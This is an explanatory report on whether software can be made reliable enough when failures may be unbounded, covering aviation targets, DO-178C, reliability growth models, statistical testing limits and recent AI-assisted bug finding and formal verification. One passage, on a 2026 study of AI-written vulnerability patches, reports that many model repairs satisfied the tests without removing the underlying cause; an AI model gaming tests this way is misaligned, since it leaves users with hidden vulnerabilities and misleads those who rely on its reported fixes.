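# Can software be made reliable enough when a failure has no limit on its cost?

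## What does it mean for software to be reliable enough?

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often programs fail in use and how to estimate this beforehand. Much of it was developed for systems whose failure can kill, such as flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines. Engineers usually set a target, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, then try to build a system that meets it and collect evidence that it does. How strict the target should be depends on how much harm a failure can do. Most software failures do little harm and can be fixed, but a failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. Some people argue that the harm from some failures, including those of very advanced AI, has no upper limit, and that only perfect software would be reliable enough. Judging that argument requires defining "reliable", "safe" and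 "proven", because each has several meanings in ordinary speech.

### Faults, failures and chance

A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program or its design. A failure is an event in which the running system does something it should not, or does not do what it should. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) treats failure as a dynamic concept that applies to software in execution. A reviewer can find a fault by reading the code without running it. A fault may also remain in a program for decades without causing a failure, because the conditions that would trigger it never arise.

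What counts as a failure depends on what the system should have done, which may differ from what its designers wrote down. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft aquaplaned without its wheels turning. The software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft overran the runway. The fault lay in the specification, the precise statement of what a program is supposed to do. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, draws on incident reports and anecdotal evidence to attribute essentially all failures of flight software to improper requirements and none to programming errors.

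Most programs are deterministic. The same input in the same circumstances produces the same output, so a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. We can still speak of the probability that such a program fails, because, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, nobody can predict when the next input that triggers the fault will arrive. Suppose a program mishandles one in ten million of the sensor readings it might receive, and receives a thousand fresh readings an hour in random order. It will fail on average once in ten thousand hours.

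A reliability figure therefore describes a program in a particular environment. If the aircraft moves to a route where the readings that cause failures are more common, its software will fail more often even though the code is the same. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Engineers measure the reliability of a continuously operating system, such as a flight control computer, by its failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. For a system that acts only when needed, such as one that shuts down a reactor, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act when needed. Littlewood's examples show how widely requirements vary. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand.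 Aircraft flight control may face a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and people have mentioned one in a trillion for some railway applications.

The reactor figure is stricter than it looks beside the others, because it counts failures per demand rather than per hour. If a reactor calls on its protection system once a year, one failure in a thousand demands means one failure in a thousand years, or nearly nine million hours. The primary system also did not have to meet the full reliability requirement alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, put the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole at one failure in ten million demands.

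### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether software can have "arbitrarily high assurance" may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether developers can bring the failure rate as close to zero as they like if they work at it long enough. Removing faults usually lowers the rate, but repairs can introduce new faults. Littlewood examined the failure record of a system in use and could not tell whether its rate would eventually approach zero or level off above it.

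Another question is whether the failure rate can be exactly zero. It cannot be for a physical part, since metal fatigues and insulation perishes, but a program does not wear out. If it contains no fault that could cause a particular kind of failure, it will never fail in that way, however long it runs. This property is fault-freeness, which Rushby calls perfection. He judges it against what the requirements should have been, so the Warsaw software was not perfect even though it met its written requirements. Fault-freeness covers only the kind of failure under consideration, so a program may be free of every fault that could endanger an aircraft and still misspell a label on a screen.

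The evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system are called its assurance, which can be weak even when the system is excellent. Jackson compares software without evidence behind it to a download from an unknown website, which nobody should call safe just because it happens not to contain a virus. According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody ever knows with certainty that a system meets a stated failure probability, because doubts remain about the assumptions in the reasoning and the validity of the evidence.

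That leaves two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a million hours. The failure rate is a property of the system, while the 99% reflects how good the engineer's evidence is. Another month of testing without a failure would raise the engineer's confidence without changing the program. A person can therefore consistently believe that a program has a failure rate of zero and that nobody will ever be certain of it, so an argument that certainty is unattainable does not show that the failure rate is above zero.

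### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known target in the field comes from civil aviation. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure condition is a state, such as thrust reversing in mid-flight, that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in and around it.

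The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking that total directly would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was hardly practical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

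10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) set out the same steps and wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that they had assumed the 100 "arbitrarily". The target is thus a past accident rate multiplied by a rough share and divided by that arbitrary 100. It roughly reflects the level of danger regulators thought reasonable to carry over into new designs, not what software engineers can achieve or demonstrate.

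Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. If a given catastrophic condition has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each hour, it should occur 0.09 times on average over the life of the fleet, which means about a 9% chance that it ever happens. That roughly fits the FAA's verbal standard, under which nobody should anticipate such a condition in the whole operational life of the type.

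If the type really had 100 of these conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet could expect nine catastrophes in total. Rushby does a similar calculation for 100 aircraft flying for 33 years, about ten million hours in all, and gets an expected total of one. He notes that recent types run to thousands of aircraft, which are used more heavily and stay in service longer. Under the same hourly limit, the expected number of catastrophes therefore rises as fleets grow.

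The FAA does not treat the figure as a forecast or as a goal for accident rates. Meeting it on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, almost regardless of that failure's calculated probability. These rules provide much of the safety that people tend to credit to the number.

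### Standards that prescribe practices

A single aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can check the target by observation alone. For physical components, engineers can combine known failure rates to estimate how often a whole system will fail. The JAA excluded this method for software because it was not feasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained after development and testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) therefore quotes the one-in-a-billion requirement with the qualification "excluding software faults".

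Regulators rely instead on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, done more rigorously where a failure would be worse. For airborne software the usual guideline is DO-178C, under which each piece of software gets a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The counts of objectives below come from Rushby and colleagues, and the probabilities come from the FAA.

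| Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour, about | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft) | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous (large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries) | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major (significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries) | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor (slight loss of safety margin) | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
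| No safety effect | none | E | none |

The objectives concern the development process. Developers must write plans and requirements, review them, trace each requirement through to code and tests, and have people outside the development team do some of the checks. At Level A they must also derive tests from the requirements and show that those tests exercise the code's branching logic in detail. None of this measures a failure rate. Yet a developer who moves from Level B to Level A meets only two more objectives, with more independent checking, and may then supply software for functions whose failure-rate limit is a hundred times stricter. Rushby asks why more evidence that software is correct should justify a belief that it fails less often, and calls this a conundrum. He treats the evidence as grounds for confidence that the software has no relevant faults at all, an idea that has its own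 mathematics.

It is hard to establish whether the levels deliver what the table implies. *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a 2014 paper on the previous edition, found no public evidence of the defect rate in Level A software, or of any difference between the levels. It cites one comparison by Andy German, who used automated code analysis and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. The safety record was still impressive. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software. That record now needs a qualification, because in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Even before those crashes, Rushby suspected that part of the success came from the industry's caution, experience and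 habit of investigating every accident.

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems. It has four safety integrity levels. The more a plant's safety depends on a system, the higher the system's level and the stricter the practices its developer should follow. Littlewood and Strigini think this is a reasonable way to build good systems, but they find it "astonishing" that the engineers who depend on the standard have never agreed on what following the practices for a given level shows about how dependable the resulting system is.

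### Recoverable, irreversible and unbounded failures

Aviation's categories rank failures by severity. For this report's question, it helps to ask separately whether anyone can undo the damage and whether it has a limit.

A failure is recoverable if people can fix the fault and either return the system and those affected to where they were or compensate for the loss. Jackson describes a Chicago hospital that lost its entire pharmacy database one night and rebuilt its patients' medication records from paper printouts at the nurses' stations.

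A failure is irreversible if nobody can undo the damage, whatever its size. In Panama in 2001, patients died of overdoses from a radiotherapy machine with poorly engineered software. Correcting the software could protect later patients, but it could not undo those deaths.

A failure is unbounded if nobody can give an upper limit for the loss. For example, if a trading program sells borrowed shares by mistake, the firm has to buy them back at whatever they then cost. A share price has no ceiling, so the firm cannot set an upper limit on its loss in advance. In a stricter sense, a failure is unbounded only if the expected loss, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities, may be infinite. A loss with no ceiling can still have a finite average if the larger losses are rare enough.

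Irreversible and unbounded are different properties. The deaths in Panama were irreversible, but they could not outnumber the patients treated. The trading loss has no limit, but someone could in principle repay it.

The aviation target applies to losses that are irreversible but bounded. Nobody can undo a crash, and even a small rate adds up over enough flights, but the worst case is roughly the loss of a full aircraft and whatever it hits. Crashes had also happened often enough for officials to look up their frequency, decide that new aircraft should do no worse, and divide that frequency to set a target. If a failure with no limit on its losses has never happened, there is no such frequency to start from and no obvious point at which the target is low enough.

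## How far does finding and fixing bugs lower the failure rate?

The most direct way to make software more reliable is to run it, wait for it to fail and fix the fault responsible. Each successful repair lowers the failure rate, but in practice by less and less, because later faults cause fewer failures. Later faults also take longer to appear, so progress toward a strict target slows.

### Why returns diminish

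Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 6,380 seconds of running and 40 failures, a statistical model put the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. The estimate had grown less than fourfold while the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold. Littlewood's research centre found diminishing returns in every set of failure data it had analysed.

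The main cause is that faults differ enormously in how often they lead to failure. Those that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so early repairs lower the failure rate the most. The best-known measurements come from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in the company's software. For each of nine products, Adams estimated the share of faults in each of eight classes, defined by how long the software would run on average before a given fault caused a failure. The shares of faults below are for one product, as Littlewood reproduces them. The shares of failures come from dividing each class's share of faults by its average running time before failure, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

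| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In every product, about a third of the faults fell into the rarest class, where each would show up about once in 5,000 years of use. Such faults come to light only because a product has many users. Between them, 5,000 customers running a program all year should meet each of these faults about once. In the table, the rarest third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures, and the most frequent 2% cause about two-thirds of them. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) treats a share of faults as a share of failures when it concludes from Adams's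 data that statistical testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures.

Suppose a new program has 100 faults in these proportions, and its developers correctly fix each one as soon as it causes a failure. At first, the program fails about once a year. After its users had run it for a combined 1,000 months, the developers would have fixed about 17 faults and cut the failure rate by almost 90%. Another 9,000 months would cut the remaining rate by about four-fifths, but half of the original faults would still be there.

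Adams studied when users should install fixes for faults they had not yet encountered. He found that most of the benefit of such preventive fixes comes from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which people find early in a product's life. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user would do better to wait until the fault caused trouble, because fixes can introduce faults of their own. This advice is sensible when users can recover from the trouble, but not when a single failure would be catastrophic.

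### Two forecasts for the long run

Engineers use reliability growth models to forecast a program's failure rate from its record of failures and repairs. Two broad families of these models give conflicting long-run forecasts.

In the model that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, a program starts with a finite stock of faults, and every fault is equally likely to show itself in any given hour. If there are *a* faults on average at the start, and each has a small chance *b* of appearing per hour, the failure rate after *t* hours is:

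λ(t) = a b e^(−bt)

The failure rate then decays exponentially. It falls by the same factor over every equal period and quickly approaches zero as the bugs run out.

John Musa and Okumoto proposed a different curve in 1984. In their model each repair lowers the failure rate by about the same percentage, so in absolute terms each repair achieves less than the one before. If the rate starts at λ₀ and each repair reduces it by a proportion θ, the rate after *t* hours is:

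λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

Once *t* is large, the failure rate is roughly k/t, where k = 1/θ. It still tends to zero, but so slowly that the expected total number of failures grows without limit.

The difference is easy to miss early on. In the example below, both programs start with one failure every ten hours. The exponential program has 100 faults, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given hour, and the other program has k = 10.

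| Hours of running | Failures per hour, exponential | Failures per hour, roughly k/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0091 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000045 | 0.00099 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000000002 | 0.00050 |

At 1,000 hours, the k/t program has the lower failure rate. But the exponential program reaches one failure in a billion hours after about two years of running, while the k/t program would need more than a million years.

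For large programs the evidence favours k/t. In 1999 Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained how this can happen even though each separate fault follows an exponential law. A fault that causes λ failures per hour survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). If all faults had the same λ, the whole program would improve exponentially too. In Adams's data, however, the most frequent faults appear about 3,000 times as often as the rarest. Suppose instead that there are about as many faults with rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on down. The number of faults near any rate λ is then proportional to k/λ, and adding up what they all contribute gives:

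∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k/t

After *t* hours of testing, nearly all the faults with rates far above 1/t are gone, and those with rates far below 1/t hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from faults with rates near 1/t. Testing ten times as long removes those faults, and most failures then come from faults with rates about a tenth as high.

The rare faults in Adams's data fit this pattern well and the frequent ones less well, so k/t is an approximation. It must also stop holding eventually, since a program has a finite number of possible inputs and trying them all would leave no failures to find. Any large program has far too many inputs to try them all.

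The "Murphy's law" in the paper's title refers to a further result, that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests applied. Bugs outside the tested area all survive. The three researchers say this matches their experience, in which a team tests a program until failures become rare, then hands it to another tester who quickly finds important bugs.

### The worst case for a given number of faults

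Developers seldom know how many of a program's faults cause failures often and how many cause them rarely. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for any mix of the two, as long as someone can estimate the total number of faults.

Take one fault that causes λ failures per hour while it is present. It remains undiscovered after *T* hours of use with probability e^(−λT), and it can cause failures only if it is still there. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is therefore:

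λ e^(−λT)

A fault with a very high λ contributes little, because it has almost certainly shown itself and gone. A fault with a very low λ also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, where the derivative with respect to λ is zero:

e^(−λT) (1 − λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T

The worst fault is thus one that appears on average once in *T* hours. Putting λ = 1/T back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so *N* faults together contribute at most:

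N / (eT)

With 100 faults and 100,000 hours of use, the expected failure rate is at most 100 / (2.718 × 100,000), or about 0.00037 failures per hour, which is about one failure every 2,700 hours.

The derivation assumes that people use the program in much the same way throughout, that developers correctly fix each fault the first time it appears, and that removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others. Under those conditions, the program's real failure rate is usually below the bound, because it would reach the bound only if every fault had a rate of exactly 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the real rate is about a quarter of the bound.

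Bishop and Bloomfield also checked the bound against failure records. In an experiment on three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults between them, most results stayed within the bound, and a faulty repair caused the only large violation. One commercial system exceeded the bound at times, possibly because people had begun to use or test it in new ways. For the commercial systems, Bishop and Bloomfield set *N* at about one and a half times the number of faults already found, so these checks provide little evidence about whether anyone could have estimated *N* before release.

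The usual way to estimate the number of faults is to multiply the program's length by a typical fault density. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, or fewer than 100 in a program of 100,000 lines. The best results Ladkin knew of came from the company Praxis, which measured 0.04 defects per thousand lines in a smart card project of that size, or four in total. With four faults, the bound after 100,000 hours falls to about 0.000015 failures per hour.

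Even with a single fault left, the bound reaches aviation's one in a billion only after about 370 million hours, about four times the lifetime flying hours of the 1,000-aircraft fleet in the earlier example. The real failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but this reasoning cannot establish this.

### When a repair adds a fault

Repairs sometimes go wrong. Brady and colleagues mention a variant of their model, which they trace to Adams, in which every 100 repairs reduce the number of faults by only 85. Suppose the other 15 repairs each replace the old fault with a new one. Developers would then need about 118 repairs to clear 100 original faults, because they must also repair the faults they add. If each repair added one new fault on average, repairs would not reduce the number of faults.

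New features have a similar effect. If developers add one fault a month and fix each fault when it causes a failure, the program will settle at about one failure a month, because they will then be removing faults as fast as they add them. Brady and colleagues derive a similar lower limit for species, in which mutation keeps adding defects.

A fault introduced by a repair also raises the worst-case bound, because users have had only the time since the repair to meet it. If a program has run for 100,000 hours and a repair 1,000 hours ago introduced one fault, that fault alone could contribute up to 0.00037 failures per hour, as much as 100 faults together that had been there from the start. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the difference fades with further use, so their long-term forecast still holds.

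For a safety-critical system, the short term matters too. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for such systems, because a bad fix could raise the failure rate by any amount, and the record from before the fix is no evidence of its effect. A cautious engineer treats the repaired program as new and counts only the time it has run without failure since the fix, which means discarding the evidence from all the earlier running.

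### Does the supply of bugs run out?

Growth models describe faults found through use or random testing. Someone who reads the code can find a fault no matter how rarely it would cause a failure, so the k/t law need not hold for faults found by reading. Careful reading was too slow and expensive to apply to millions of lines until 2026, when AI made it practical.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in the Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, and the engineers rated 180 of those as high severity. One of the bugs that AI models found was 20 years old. Another appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows. Years of fuzzing, which automatically tests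 a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, had missed it. The engineers say there are still more bugs to find.

The 423 fixes don't show that Firefox's failure rate fell by much. Some of them change almost nothing for ordinary users, who hardly ever open a table of that size by accident. Those fixes matter because an attacker can build such a page on purpose. The jump in fixes also doesn't mean that the code had got worse, since Mozilla was searching with a much better tool. A falling number of finds from an equally good search would be evidence that the bugs were running out.

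If two different search methods keep finding the same bugs, there may be few others left. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This count tends to understate the overlap, so Groß also ran dedicated experiments, which put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, each tool finds many bugs that the other misses. Both tools look for bugs in newly added code, so developers are also adding new bugs as existing ones are found.

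Fixing bugs is now slower than finding them. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as real. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to assess bugs and to write and release fixes. Finding a bug doesn't reduce the danger until somebody installs a fix, and may increase it if the bug becomes public.

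AI can write the fixes as well, with mixed results so far. In 2026 Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). A repair passed only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs passed. Many closed only some of the routes or satisfied the tests without removing the underlying cause, and some altered the program's behaviour. The researchers deliberately chose complicated cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that each reported fix removes exactly one fault.

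### Removing a whole class of faults

Developers can sometimes make a whole kind of fault impossible, so they don't have to find each instance. Firefox runs the code from web pages in a sandbox, which limits what it can do to the rest of the computer. Security researchers had escaped this sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default in the privileged part of the browser, so that nobody could alter them there, instead of fixing each escape route separately. When the AI models later looked for escapes, the logs showed many attempts to tamper with prototypes, which the freeze had blocked.

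Memory-safe programming languages rule out a large class of bugs. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, a small mistake can make a program use memory it has already released, or write past the end of the space it was given. Attackers can often exploit such mistakes to take control of a computer. In a language such as Rust, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that could misuse memory in these ways, or adds checks that stop the program before it does so. Programmers can override the rules only in sections they mark as unsafe. In the rest of the code, the language rules out memory errors that would have shown up once in 5,000 years as well as those that would have shown up every day.

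Google has moved new Android code towards memory-safe languages since about 2019. Its security team reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to below 20% in 2025. But Android still has serious vulnerabilities. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the most severe of that month's flaws let an attacker run code on a device without any action by its user.

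Memory safety does not prevent logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule specific to its purpose. For example, a database can return the wrong records without misusing any memory. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, says that attention is shifting to these bugs as languages like Rust spread. A compiler cannot reject them as a class, because the rules differ from program to program and are often unwritten.

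Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test of how well AI can find such bugs. The researchers took 21 logic bugs that people had already found and fixed, all in widely used software for storing data, reading images or compressing files. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and let it try four methods, three times per bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each attempt. It scored a find if any of them produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, reports the results:

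| Method | Bugs found from the code alone (of 21) | Bugs found when told the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: trying to argue that the code is correct and seeing where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution: analysing many inputs at once with algebra | 0 | 2 |

Newer models find more bugs. With code review and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But somebody had already found all 21 bugs, and those still hidden may be harder to find.

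Telling the model the rule made more difference than choosing between the two best methods, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what a program is supposed to do. Once developers have written a rule precisely, they can also try to prove that no violations remain, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports for security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

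The logic bug researchers also found new faults, some of them in the tools programmers use to rule out whole classes of bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program, written entirely in the safe part of Rust, that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler had accepted such code for more than seven years. The researchers also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of the operating system. A fault in such a tool can undermine every program that depends on it, but developers know where to look for it, and one repair to the compiler protects every program they then rebuild.

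## How much failure-free operation would show that a failure rate is very low?

Removing faults improves a program but doesn't measure its reliability. The most direct way to measure reliability is to run the finished program unchanged and count the failures. The best possible result is zero, but a fairly unreliable program can also get through a short test without failing. A longer test can rule out more of these programs.

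### The limit that a clean record supports

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who want confidence *C* that the rate is below some limit must run the program until one exactly at that limit would have only a 1 − *C* chance of getting through:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

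After *T* hours without failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*T* per hour, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A thousand failure-free hours, for example, support a limit of three failures per thousand hours. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 billion for 99%. A single copy running continuously would take about 340,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same 3 billion and 4.6 billion hours for the standard's strictest level.

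The formula also works for systems that act on demand. About 4,600 demands without failure would support the one-in-a-thousand limit for Sizewell B's primary protection system with 99% confidence, and engineers can simulate that many. But Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Supporting that limit with even 95% confidence would take 3 billion demands without failure.

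Here, 95% confidence means that a program worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, but a program that passes may have much less than a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose 1,000 programs are tested, of which ten never fail and 990 are slightly worse than the limit. The ten that never fail all pass, and so do about 50 of the others, so only about one in six of the programs that pass meets the limit.

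### What a clean record predicts

To get the probability that a particular program is good, an assessor has to say how likely that was before the test. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini did this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. They described the assessor's initial belief with two numbers, *a* and *b*. The ratio *a*/*b* is the failure rate the assessor expects, and *b* measures how many hours of running that belief is worth. After *T* hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is:

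((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

For an assessor who starts from near ignorance, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this becomes:

T / (T + t)

When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for a second year without failing. The assessor can be 95% sure only that it will run without failing for the next 19 days.

This is consistent with the assessor's 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*T*, because a failure within the next *T* hours would still be likely at many rates below that limit. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier had about a 91% chance of flying its 90 million hours without a given catastrophic condition. To predict a 91% chance from testing alone, the assessor would need more than 900 million failure-free hours.

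A stronger initial belief reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only a thousand. With *a* = 1, a program that has run for *T* hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another *b* + *T* hours, so *b* must be 999,000 hours. The assessor must therefore believe before the test that the program has an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours.

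Such a belief might come from the record of the development method. If all *n* earlier projects met their targets, and the assessor knew nothing else about the method, the probability that the next project will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because no new project is quite like the old ones. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their view the improvement is not dramatic. Evidence that the program has no relevant faults at all may give more confidence, and a later section discusses it.

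### Why testing longer or fixing more does not reach the target

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first considered black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs without looking at the code. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, so a system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the high price of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

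Growth models forecast a program's future failure rate from the faults already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, and found that testing would still have taken far too long. As testers removed six bugs from one program, its probability of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to estimate that the program would reach the target after testers had removed 23 bugs. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

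These figures rest on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the data. A better model would not shorten the wait, because testers can't fix a rare bug until they encounter it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise attribute the difficulty to how little information a failure record contains.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can run each one quickly, a short test can represent a long period of use. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, for one failure in a system that just meets their target, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

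| How often the system receives an input in service | Average test time before one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

This kind of test suits a reactor protection system, which may face one demand a year, but not a flight control computer, which reads its sensors ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

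### More copies and faster machines

Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. A million copies of a program running day and night would log 3 billion hours in about four months. Some products have shown very high reliability in this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But if customers are already using the copies, they take the risk before the evidence is available.

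Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for one hour is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. A program may have a counter that works for 65,535 steps and then overflows, causing a failure. Or it may mishandle 29 February. If such a program started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Running more copies would not have revealed the fault sooner, because they would all have reached that date at the same time.

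Some researchers conclude that the usual statistical models are unjustified for most software, because the chance of failure changes with the program's memory and surroundings. Their examples don't require such a broad conclusion. If a flight computer restarts before every flight, testers can count whole flights instead of hours, and a million separate flights are a reasonable sample. The sample would still have to include long flights and unusual dates. For a program that runs for years without restarting, there may be no short test that represents its use.

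Simulation can supply the long runs and the unusual dates. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers had made very extensive testing feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment, including the oracle, which is whatever decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle is built on the same misunderstanding as the program, it will accept wrong answers however many tests the engineers run.

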